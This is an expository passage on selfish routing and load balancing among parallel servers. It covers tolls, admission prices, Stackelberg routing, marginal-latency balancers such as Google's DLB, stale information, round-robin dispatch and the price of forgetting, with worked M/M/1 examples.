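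When fixed tolls enforce the optimal split and count as a cost, the total cost under affine latencies can reach twice the optimal delay. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues cite this worst case in *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (2025) and study a way to avoid it, in which the operator threatens users with extra delay instead of charging them.

In the running example, the operator would forecast traffic of 8 jobs per second and announce that every job at the fast server will take an extra 0.17 s whenever the load there exceeds 6. At the optimal split, with a load of 6 at the fast server and 2 at the middle one, no extra delay occurs. Any user who moved from the middle server to the fast one would trigger the delay and still have a latency of 0.5 s. The optimal split is therefore an equilibrium without anyone paying a toll, in the looser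 sense that allows for jumps in latency.

This mechanism depends on an accurate forecast. If traffic is 8.1 instead of the forecast 8, the middle server becomes slower than 0.5 s, some users move, and the extra delay takes effect. Every job then takes 0.51 s, compared with 0.41 s if the operator had done nothing. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that, for affine latencies, their best mechanism keeps total latency within twice the optimum however wrong the forecast is, and that no mechanism that is optimal under a correct forecast can guarantee a lower ratio. Selfish routing alone stays within 4/3 of the optimum for such latencies, so an operator with poor forecasts is safer leaving the users alone or using a mechanism that needs no forecast. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* develops a forecast-free mechanism that also adds delay and brings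 the worst-case ratio below 4/3. For two roads, the best possible ratio is about 1.19.

### Users who value time differently

A money toll affects all users equally only if they value time equally. *Load Balancing and Routing Games with Admission Price*, by Bodas, Ganesh and Manjunath, studies two M/M/1 servers, one of which charges for entry, and two groups of small users. It proves that the group that values time less uses the priced server only if everyone in the other group does.

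Suppose there are only the fast and middle servers, and two groups of users each send 4 jobs per second. One group values a second of waiting at 3 cents and the other at 1 cent. A price of 0.17 cents per job at the fast server again produces loads of 6 jobs per second there and 2 at the middle server. The fast server gets all the jobs from the 3-cent group and half of those from the 1-cent group. The average waiting cost per job is 0.71 cents, compared with 0.80 cents without a price.

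The price that minimises waiting costs is higher, about 0.32 cents, and gives loads of 5.63 and 2.37 with an average cost of 0.69 cents. Most of the jobs at the fast server now belong to impatient users, so delay there costs more than it would at the average user's value of time. The operator can measure delays but not what they cost users, so it needs another way to find the right price.

The owner of a server may prefer revenue to short queues, and Bodas and colleagues calculate the price that maximizes revenue separately from the price that keeps queues short. In the running example, the middle and slow servers together cannot carry 8 jobs per second. If users cannot stay away, some must therefore use the fast server whatever its price, and its owner's revenue grows without limit as the price rises.

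### Charging under last-come-first-served service

When a server takes jobs in order of arrival, the operator can estimate the delay a job causes but cannot identify the later jobs it will delay. Bell and Stidham's *Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers* offers another charging scheme for exponential service times, in which the server always works on the newest job, as in the earlier derivation of the delay that users ignore.

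A newcomer then delays each job present by 1/(μ − x) seconds on average, so a charge of that amount per job present equals the total delay the newcomer is expected to cause. At the fast server with a load of 6, the charge is 0.33 s per job. A third of newcomers find the server empty and pay nothing, while one who finds five jobs pays 1.67 s. The average is 0.67 s, the same as the toll in the table. Users who cannot see the queue before they choose a server expect to pay that average, so the optimal split becomes the equilibrium.

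Without the charge, users would return to the selfish split even with this order of service, because a job that interrupts others is interrupted by later ones and the average latency stays at 1/(μ − x).

Handing the payments to the jobs that the newcomer interrupts would also undo the toll's effect, though it might seem fair. During its stay of W seconds, a job would collect W from each of xW newcomers on average. The total, xW², equals the toll it paid on arrival, so the net charge would be zero at every server.

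### A penalty on fast servers

Kishor and Niyogi propose a penalty that depends on a server's speed instead of its load. Dispatchers still minimise the latency of their own jobs, but they multiply the latency at server j by 1 + βμ_j/μ_min, where μ_min is the rate of the slowest server and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, the multipliers are 1 + 9β, 1 + 4β and 1 + β. The penalty affects dispatchers' choices but does not slow any job down, and Kishor and Niyogi exclude it from the system's total delay.

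With small users, the penalty makes spare capacities proportional to the multipliers. At λ = 8, the optimal spare capacities are 3 and 2. Setting β to 1/6 gives multipliers of 2.5, 1.67 and 1.17. The first two are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the average latency falls from 0.4 s to the optimal 0.375 s.

A stronger penalty overshoots the optimal split. At β = 1 the average is 0.404 s, slightly worse than with no penalty. As β grows further, the loads approach a split proportional to speed, which averages 0.50 s.

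The right strength also depends on the number of dispatchers, because large dispatchers already account for some of the delay they cause. For two equal dispatchers at λ = 8, the best β is 1/36. A β of 1/6 would raise their average latency from 0.376 s to 0.382 s.

Kishor and Niyogi prove that, for dispatchers of equal size, the penalty never reduces the number of active servers and shifts load from faster servers to slower ones. These changes do not guarantee a shorter average latency. They prove an improvement if the new loads lie on the straight line between the old equilibrium and the optimal split. If the penalty moves the loads a fraction θ of the way along this line, the excess delay falls by at least a fraction θ.

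With two active servers, the loads are always on the line unless the penalty overshoots. With three, they are usually off it, but the penalty can still help. For small users at λ = 11 and β = 1/6, the loads are about 7.59, 3.06 and 0.34 jobs per second. These loads are off the line because the equilibrium and the optimum both put exactly 3 jobs per second on the middle server, but the average latency still falls from 1 s to 0.84 s.

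For small users, √μ is a better multiplier, which gives 3, 2 and 1 in the example. Users then equalise √μ/(μ − x), as the square-root rule requires, and start using idle servers at the planner's thresholds. The operator could implement this by charging jobs for each second they stay, at a rate worth 2 s of delay at the fast server, 1 s at the middle one and nothing at the slow one. At λ = 8 the charges per job are 0.67 s at the fast server and 0.5 s at the middle one, as in the table. These rates stay correct when traffic changes, unlike a fixed toll per job, but the operator must know the service rates.

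### Routing part of the traffic centrally

A planner who cannot charge users may still control some of the jobs. Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1997) studied a manager who routes part of the traffic first, knowing that the other users will then choose selfishly. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Unlike a dispatcher, the manager aims to reduce the delay of all jobs, including those of other users.

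At λ = 8, a manager who controls 2 jobs per second can achieve the optimal split by sending them all to the middle server. The other 6 jobs per second go to the fast server, where they take 0.33 s. None of them would finish sooner by switching to the middle server, where jobs take 0.5 s.

In the optimal split of M/M/1 servers, the fastest server always has the lowest latency. Selfish users will not choose any other server at those loads, so the manager must supply all the traffic on the others. The share needed rises with traffic:

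| Total traffic | Traffic the manager must control | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 16% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 11 | 3.5 | 32% |
| 13 | 4.5 | 35% |

With much less control, the manager may achieve nothing. Suppose λ = 8 and the manager sends 1 job per second to the middle server. That server carries 1.5 jobs per second at the selfish equilibrium, so users send 0.5 there instead of 1.5, and the loads stay the same. The manager's traffic changes that server's load only once it exceeds 1.5 jobs per second.

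Roughgarden proved that, for parallel links with any latency functions, a manager who controls a fraction α of the traffic can keep the total delay within 1/α times the optimum. The manager calculates the optimal split and fills the servers with the highest latencies first. With a quarter of the traffic, the guarantee is only a factor of 4, although in the example a quarter is enough to reach the exact optimum at λ = 8. Roughgarden also proved that finding the manager's best strategy is NP-hard, even with linear latencies, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

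The improvement depends on the manager's own jobs taking 50% longer than everyone else's, so the arrangement suits background work better than a company's paying customers.

### Faster servers instead of better routing

An operator can also accept selfish routing and buy faster servers. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total delay of selfish users never exceeds that of an optimal split of twice the traffic. For M/M/1 servers, this becomes a statement about speed, because

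1/(2μ − x) = ½ × 1/(μ − x/2)

A server with its rate doubled has half the latency at load x that the old server had at load x/2. So if users of the doubled servers are in equilibrium with traffic λ, halving all the loads gives the equilibrium of the old servers with traffic λ/2. The total delay is the same in both cases, since the doubled servers carry twice as many jobs at half the latency. By the theorem, this delay is at most that of the optimal split of λ on the old servers, so selfish routing on the doubled servers is never worse than optimal routing on the old ones.

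Doubling the speed is usually far more than enough. At λ = 13, users of the doubled servers would average 0.15 s, while the optimal split on the old servers averages 2.54 s. In the running example, these increases in the speed of all three servers would bring selfish users down to the planner's original average latency:

| Total traffic | Speed increase needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 2.6% |
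| 11 | 3.4% |
| 13 | 1.3% |

The largest capacity increase needed at any traffic level is about 6%. A small increase can be enough even when selfish routing has a much higher average latency than the optimal split. In the earlier example with 1,000 jobs per second and servers of rates 1001.1 and 1.1, selfish routing almost doubles the average latency. Speeding up both servers by 0.1% would make up for it, because this adds about one job per second to the fast server's rate and nearly doubles its spare capacity.

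For queues close to capacity, the cost ratio therefore overstates the expense of correcting selfish routing. Whether an operator should buy the extra speed or set up tolls depends on what each costs, and adding a few percent to the capacity of a large fleet can still be expensive.

### Load balancers that use marginal latency

A company that owns all the routers can program each one to choose servers by marginal cost instead of latency, so it does not need tolls. This works even if the routers do not coordinate.

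*Distributed Load Balancing with Workload-Dependent Service Rates* (Zhang, Balseiro and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind for servers that work faster when they have more jobs, such as graphics processors that handle requests in batches. If a server with N jobs completes μ(N) jobs per second, one more job raises that rate by about μ′(N). The rule sends each new job to the server where this increase is largest.

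The rule agrees with marginal cost. In steady state, the load x equals μ(N), so a small increase in load raises the number of jobs present by 1/μ′(N) times that increase. The number of jobs present is the total delay, so 1/μ′(N) is the marginal cost. The server that gains the most speed from another job is therefore also the one where another unit of load adds the least total delay.

The simulation has two servers with service rates of N/(1 + N) and N/(16 + N), where N is the number of jobs at the server. Both rates can approach 1 job per second, but a lone job takes 2 s at the first server and 17 s at the second. At 1.6 jobs per second, ignoring random variation, the average latency is 28 s under the optimal split, 35 s if routers equalise the number of jobs, and 42.5 s if they equalise latency. In simulations with random arrivals at 70% to 95% of capacity, the marginal rule stayed close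 to the optimum, while the other two rules had much higher latency when the servers were busy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in the limit of many very small jobs, the rule brings the system to the optimal split from any starting point. This holds even if each router can reach only some of the servers, and no router needs to know the total traffic. The gap to the optimum closes at a steady pace when it is large and exponentially when it is small. If there is more traffic than the servers can handle, the rule still completes as many jobs as possible. The theorem requires each additional job to raise a server's output, but by less than the job before it. An M/M/1 server does not meet this condition because it works at full speed with a single job. The model also ignores travel time between routers and servers.

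*DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for travel time. Google has used it since November 2024 to distribute requests for thousands of machine-learning services, including its Gemini models, among data centres. Routers at the entry points choose a group of servers, and a second layer of routers picks a server within the group. The second layer continually fits a model of how latency depends on the number of requests present, and the first layer fetches the latest model and request count every few milliseconds.

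Google's engineers can configure each service to route by the number of requests per server, by latency, or by marginal latency. Routing by latency provably leads to the selfish equilibrium, even though a single company controls every router, while routing by marginal latency provably comes close to the optimum. The proofs cover routers that shift their probabilities gradually and act on information delayed by travel time. They guarantee convergence from any starting point, unlike the analysis of the 2025 router that compared marginal costs between distant data centres.

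Marginal latency is harder to estimate than latency, which is why Google keeps the other two options. At an M/M/1 server the marginal latency is μW², so overestimating W by 10% overestimates the marginal latency by 21%. Balseiro and colleagues report that routing by request count works well when jobs take much longer than the network delay and the hardware is the same everywhere.

When Google moved 68 services from its older load balancer to the new one, median latency fell by 17%, mean latency by 13%, and 95th-percentile latency by 13%. These figures adjust for changes in the number of requests and for differences between services. Google could also run its hardware at 20% higher utilization on average.

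The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from marginal routing. The older balancer minimised network travel time and updated its routing only every few tens of seconds, so fresher information alone could explain much of the improvement. A test of marginal against average latency would have to change only which of the two the routers compare, and keep the servers, probes and traffic the same.

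## What users know: measured delays, memory and queue lengths

The equilibrium and the planner's split both assume that everyone knows each server's latency, remembers nothing about earlier jobs and cannot see the queues. In practice, users learn latencies from their own jobs or from a monitoring page. A program that routes jobs can remember where it sent the last one, and some systems display queue lengths.

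### Learning the latencies

Suppose all 8 jobs per second go to the fast server, where each takes 1 s. A user who tries the empty middle server finds that a job takes 0.25 s there, and stays. If others follow a few at a time, every move lowers the potential Φ, so the moves cannot cycle. They end at the only minimum of Φ, the equilibrium, with 6.5 jobs per second on the fast server and 1.5 on the middle one.

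Users can find a better server by imitation. Each user occasionally looks at another user chosen at random and copies that user's choice with a probability that rises with the time saved. *Balancing Traffic in Networks* (2009) proves that this leads to an equilibrium from almost every starting point. The exceptions are starting points where a useful server has no users to copy. The proof also assumes accurate delay measurements, which the paper calls unrealistic for networks whose delays fluctuate wildly.

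### Old measurements

Suppose users rely on a monitoring page that refreshes every 10 seconds. The loads are 6.6 and 1.4 jobs per second, so the page shows delays of 0.42 s at the fast server and 0.38 s at the middle one. If every user responds by choosing the middle server, it receives all 8 jobs per second but can complete only 4. Its queue grows by 4 jobs per second and reaches 40 by the next refresh, when everyone returns to the fast server. The middle server clears its queue in the next 10 seconds while the fast server becomes crowded, so everyone switches back at the following refresh. Ignoring random variation, the queue at the middle server averages 20 jobs, which by Little's law adds 2.5 s to the average job's delay. At equilibrium, the average total delay would be 0.4 s.

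Refreshing the posted latencies more often makes the traffic oscillations smaller but never eliminates them. Fischer and Vöcking (2005) prove this in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* for a model in which small users reconsider their routes at random times and always switch to the better route on a bulletin board of latencies.

Traffic can swing back and forth between two identical servers when users rely on delays that are posted only periodically. Suppose that a tenth of all users reconsider between one update and the next, and that server A has 52.6% of the traffic. The posted delay is shorter at B, so a tenth of A's users switch, which leaves A with 47.4%. After the next update, the posted delay is shorter at A, and a tenth of B's users switch to A. If only one user in a hundred reconsiders between updates, the swing is about ten times smaller, but traffic still overshoots an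 even split every time.

Fischer and Vöcking also prove that the split converges to the equilibrium under a gentler rule, provided the updates are not too far apart. Under this rule, users switch with a probability that depends on how much time they would save, so few of them move when the servers are nearly equal. In a related abstract, they identify the steepness of the latency functions and the maximum age of the information as two quantities that make oscillation hard to avoid.

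A rule for moving jobs between servers that was tuned in quiet hours can start to oscillate when traffic rises, because a queue's latency curve gets steeper with load. Suppose that at every refresh, g jobs per second move to the faster server for each second of difference in latency. At equilibrium, the latency curve of an active M/M/1 server has slope W², so near the equilibrium each move changes the difference by 2gW² times its size. The difference shrinks only if g is below 1/W². At λ = 8 this limit is 6.25, and g = 3 removes 96% of the difference at each refresh. At λ = 10 the limit is 2.25, and with g = 3 the difference changes sign and grows by two thirds at each refresh.

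Measured delays are also out of date by the time users see them. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes a simulation of two equivalent roads in which travel times oscillated instead of settling, because the newest figure came from the last car to finish the trip. Similarly, when a job has just spent 10 s at a server, its delay reflects the queue length 10 s ago, so longer queues produce older information.

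### A simple rule for many users

Users can settle quickly with very little information. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, by Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues, studies m tasks on n identical resources. In each round, every task picks a resource at random and compares the number of tasks there, X_j, with the number on its own resource, X_i. If X_j is smaller, the task moves with probability 1 − X_j/X_i.

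Suppose 1,000 tasks share two resources, with 800 on one and 200 on the other. About half of the 800 look at the other resource, and each of these moves with probability 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. On average 300 tasks move, which leaves 500 on each resource. The expected load after one round is exactly m/n, whatever the starting point. If every task that found a lower load moved with certainty, about 400 would move, then about 300 would move back, and the loads would end up swinging between about 667 and 333.

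Chance leaves a small imbalance, typically about 14 tasks in this example. The next round corrects it but leaves an error of about the square root of 14, and later rounds continue the pattern. Repeated square roots shrink a number very quickly, so the expected time to approximate balance grows only like log log m when there are many more tasks than resources.

Perfect balance, where no two resources differ by more than one task, takes longer. The bound is of order log log m + n⁴, and it requires changing the rule slightly so that tasks do not move to a resource with exactly one task fewer. A task gains nothing from such a move if nobody else moves. If the rule allows such moves, the expected time to perfect balance can grow exponentially with n.

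These results are for identical resources, a fixed number of tasks, and a cost that changes as soon as a task moves, so they do not carry over directly to the three servers. At a server, the queue remains after the crowd that caused it has gone.

### When users stop a little short

Users may never reach the exact equilibrium because they lack good measurements, ignore small differences or prefer a server they know. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study splits of traffic in which every user's latency is at most 1 + ε times the lowest available. For parallel servers whose latency never falls with load, the average latency is then between W/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)W, where W is the equilibrium latency.

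The proof for parallel servers is short.

1. Compared with the equilibrium, some server that was active carries no more load than before, so its latency is at most W. Nobody accepts more than 1 + ε times that, which gives the upper limit.
2. Some server with traffic carries at least as much load as at equilibrium, so its latency is at least W. Its users accept that only if no other server is faster than W/(1 + ε), which gives the lower limit.

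If users at λ = 8 tolerate a 10% difference in delay, the theorem bounds the average delay between 0.364 s and 0.44 s. The actual range is narrower, from 0.39 s to 0.413 s. The average is 0.39 s when the fast and middle servers have loads of 6.38 and 1.62, and jobs take 10% longer at the middle server. It is 0.413 s when the loads are 6.62 and 1.38, and jobs take 10% longer at the fast server. Small errors in users' judgement therefore raise the average delay only slightly on parallel servers, and they lower it if they send more jobs to the slower server.

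The same tolerance requires much more precision near capacity. At λ = 13.9, each server has 1/30 of a job per second of spare capacity, so a load error of about 0.003 jobs per second changes latency by 10%.

Small tolerances can have larger effects in general networks than on parallel servers. Cheng and Jiang join ten copies of Pigou's two roads end to end. At equilibrium everyone takes the congestible road in each copy, and the trip takes 10 hours. If each driver instead takes the constant road in one copy, with a tenth of the drivers doing so in each, every trip takes 9.1 hours and the fastest route takes 9. Drivers who tolerate a route about 1% slower than the best can therefore all save 9%. With linear latencies, the largest possible change from a tolerance of ε is of order √ε in general networks, compared with ε on parallel servers.

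### Random choice, alternation and a shared queue

Even perfectly informed users lose time because they choose queues at random. For example, two servers that each process an average of 1 job per second are busy 80% of the time when they split traffic of 1.6 jobs per second equally.

With random splitting, each server receives a Poisson stream of 0.8 jobs per second, and the latency is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 s. About a quarter of the time, one server is idle while a job waits at the other.

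Under strict alternation, odd-numbered jobs go to one server and even-numbered jobs to the other. The time between consecutive arrivals at a server is the sum of two exponential gaps, so arrivals there are no longer Poisson. Because service times are exponential, an arriving job still finds n jobs with probability (1 − σ)σⁿ for some σ.

To find σ, compare two successive arrivals at the same server. A job finds n jobs, with n at least 1, if the previous one found n − 1 + k and k jobs finished in between. If b_k is the probability that a busy server finishes k jobs in one gap, then σⁿ is the sum of b_k σ^(n−1+k) over all k, and dividing by σ^(n−1) gives

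σ = b₀ + b₁σ + b₂σ² + …

In a gap of length t, a busy server of rate 1 finishes a Poisson number of jobs with mean t, and the sum equals e^(−(1−σ)t). Averaged over one exponential gap of rate 1.6, this is 1.6/(1.6 + 1 − σ). The full gap consists of two of these, so

σ = [1.6/(2.6 − σ)]²

The solution below 1 is σ = 0.74. An arriving job finds σ/(1 − σ) = 2.84 jobs ahead of it on average, so its mean latency, including its own service, is 3.84 s. Under random splitting, the same calculation gives σ = 0.8, an average of four jobs ahead and a mean latency of 5 s.

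With one shared queue, whichever server is free takes the next job in line. Let p_n be the share of time with n jobs present. In the long run, the system passes from n jobs to n + 1 as often as it passes back. Jobs arrive at rate 1.6 and leave at rate 1 if one is present and at rate 2 if more are, so p₁ = 1.6p₀ and each later p is 0.8 times the one before. The shares add up to 1 if p₀ = 1/9. The mean number of jobs is 1.6 × (1/9) × 25 = 4.44, and dividing by 1.6 gives a mean latency of 2.78 s.

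The even split is the planner's optimum only among random splits. Alternation is 23% faster and a shared queue 44% faster.

### Who can alternate, and in what pattern

A single dispatcher can alternate between queues without seeing them, because it only has to remember its last decision. If the servers are identical and start empty, and the dispatcher sees nothing else, its best policy is round-robin, which takes the servers in strict rotation. Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *Optimal Distributed Policies for Choosing Among Multiple Servers*, prove this for jobs of equal length and credit an earlier paper by Ephremides and colleagues with the result for exponentially distributed lengths.

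When several dispatchers each remember only their own decisions and care only about their own jobs, it is an equilibrium for each to use round-robin in an order it picks at random. To any one dispatcher, the others' traffic looks the same at every server, so it can do no better than spread its own jobs evenly. The random order matters because a dispatcher would rather start elsewhere if it knew that all the others started with the first server.

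Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis argue that this equilibrium is not optimal for all the streams together. Alternating also helps less as the number of dispatchers grows. With thousands of small dispatchers, the combined traffic at each server is close to Poisson even if every dispatcher alternates, so alternating gains almost nothing over random choice.

When servers differ in speed, the dispatch pattern should give them unequal shares of the jobs. At λ = 8 the planner sends a quarter of the jobs to the middle server. If it sends every fourth job there instead of choosing at random, latency at the middle server falls from 0.5 s to 0.36 s, and arrivals at the fast server also become more regular.

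With two servers, a dispatcher can always space the jobs evenly in this way for any proportions. With more than two, an even spacing usually does not exist, as Anselmi, Gaujal and Nesti explain in *Control of Parallel Non-observable Queues* (2015). Finding the best pattern in that case is still considered difficult. Even for two servers with exponential service times, the best proportions vary with the rates in a fractal pattern.

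Their theorem shows that the difficulty fades in large systems. Suppose the dispatcher rotates through many copies of each type of server. As the number of copies grows, arrivals at each server become almost evenly spaced in time, and no other policy with the same proportions has a shorter mean wait. Finding the best proportions is then a convex problem, which standard methods can solve.

### The price of forgetting

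*The Price of Forgetting in Parallel and Non-Observable Queues* (Jonatha Anselmi and Bruno Gaujal, 2011) examines how much a dispatcher can gain from memory. It compares two dispatchers that cannot see the queues. One sends each job to a server at random, with the best possible probabilities. The other remembers all its past decisions and uses them as well as possible. The *price of forgetting* is the mean latency under the random dispatcher divided by the mean latency under the one with memory. In the example with two servers, it is 5/3.84 = 1.30.

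For exponential service times, the price of forgetting is at most 2 for any number of servers and any mix of speeds, and it approaches 2 in heavy traffic. With a very large number of identical servers, each 80% busy, round-robin makes arrivals at each server nearly regular. The equation for σ then becomes σ = e^(−(1−σ)/0.8), which gives a latency of 2.69 s and a price of forgetting of 1.86.

For other service times, the ratio depends on how much job lengths vary. Let c be the coefficient of variation of the service times. Near capacity, the wait in a queue is roughly proportional to c² plus the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. This sum is 1 + c² under random routing and would be c² with perfectly regular arrivals, so the ratio is 1 + 1/c². The ratio is 2 for exponential jobs and 1.25 for c = 2, and it grows without bound as job lengths become identical. *The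 Price of Forgetting in Parallel Routing* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2011) gives the same expression as an upper bound, with c taken from the server whose job lengths vary least.

Comparing selfish users with a dispatcher that has memory multiplies the usual cost ratio by the price of forgetting, which is at most 2. At λ = 11, selfish users of the three servers take 1.22 times as long as under the best random split, so they could take up to 2.44 times as long as under the best policy with memory. For N exponential servers, the worst-case ratio rises from N to at most 2N.

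Computing the best policy with memory exactly is an open problem, so these comparisons use a lower bound on its latency. A practical candidate is a billiard sequence, which spreads each server's turns evenly. It records the order in which a ball bouncing around a box hits the walls, with one pair of walls for each server. In the simulations of *On the Price of Anarchy and the Optimal Routing of Parallel non-Observable Queues*, an earlier report on the same problem, billiard routing came very close to the lower bound. Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home have also used it.

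### Memory at the entrance

Memory can help far more if the operator can turn jobs away. Hassin and Ravner (2026), in *Using memory to control admission to unobservable queues*, consider one M/M/1 server whose operator earns a reward for each completed job and pays for every second that jobs spend in the system. One policy admits each job with a fixed probability, and the other rejects all jobs for a fixed time after each admission. If both admit the same number of jobs, the second always has the shorter queue, because admissions never come in bursts.

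In one example, potential traffic is half the server's capacity and the reward is twice the cost of an average service time. The best random policy admits 59% of the jobs. The best gate closes for one average service time after each admission and admits 67%, yet jobs spend less time in the system. Its net benefit is 0.269 per service time, 57% more than the random policy's 0.172.

The ratio of the two benefits has no upper limit, whereas for routing the limit is 2. The ratio grows as the reward falls towards the cost of service alone. Both benefits then shrink to zero, but the random policy's shrinks much faster. The difference always stays below a fixed amount, so the ratio is very large only when there is little to gain. If the reward is large, both policies admit everyone, so memory doesn't help.

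### Visible queues

The equilibrium changes if users can see the queues. A user who finds N jobs at a first-come, first-served server of rate μ expects to spend (N + 1)/μ seconds there, whatever later users do. The best choice is the server where this time is shortest, so users don't have to work out the probabilities with which others choose each server.

When users can see the queue lengths, the activation thresholds disappear. In the running example, a lone job takes 0.25 s at the middle server, so a user prefers that server whenever it is empty and the fast one has two or more jobs. This can happen at any traffic level, whereas users who cannot see the queues leave the middle server idle until λ exceeds 5. An empty slow server takes 1 s to finish a job, so a user prefers it once the fast server has at least nine jobs and the middle one has at least four.

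If the servers are identical, each user joins the shortest queue, and Anselmi and Gaujal's slides state that this selfish policy is also optimal for the planner. For the two servers with 1.6 jobs arriving per second, the mean latency under this policy must lie between 3.84 s for blind alternation and 2.78 s for a shared queue. The shared queue is faster because a job in a separate line cannot move when the other server becomes free. If the servers differ in speed, selfish choices need not be optimal, because users ignore the delay they cause to later arrivals. The exact optimum is NP-hard to compute in general.

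More information can make users worse off. Hassin and Haviv compare this to Braess's paradox, because information gives users new strategies and the new equilibrium can be worse for everyone. Information about queue lengths also goes out of date. If many users read the same old list, they all join the queue that was shortest when someone compiled it.

Full information is rarely necessary. Wei You's *Routing Information and Stationary Limits in Many-Server Load Balancing* (2026) studies large numbers of identical exponential servers. The figures below are for 1,000 servers of rate 1 that together receive 999 jobs per second. The first two come from the single-queue formulas, and the others from You's limits for many servers with one job per second of total spare capacity.

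| What the dispatcher knows | Routing rule | Average latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random | 1,000 |
| Its own past decisions | Round-robin | about 500 |
| Which servers are idle | An idle server, otherwise random | about 3 |
| Which servers are idle or have one job | An idle server, then one with one job, otherwise random | about 2.2 |
| All queue lengths | Shortest queue | about 2.2 |

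Memory halves the delay, but a list of idle servers cuts it by more than 99%. If total spare capacity grows with the number of servers, even in proportion to the square root of that number, the list alone gives the same limiting congestion as full information. At the extreme load in the table, where total spare capacity is fixed, the dispatcher also needs a list of servers with a single job to match full information. Details about longer queues make delays less variable but don't change the mean.
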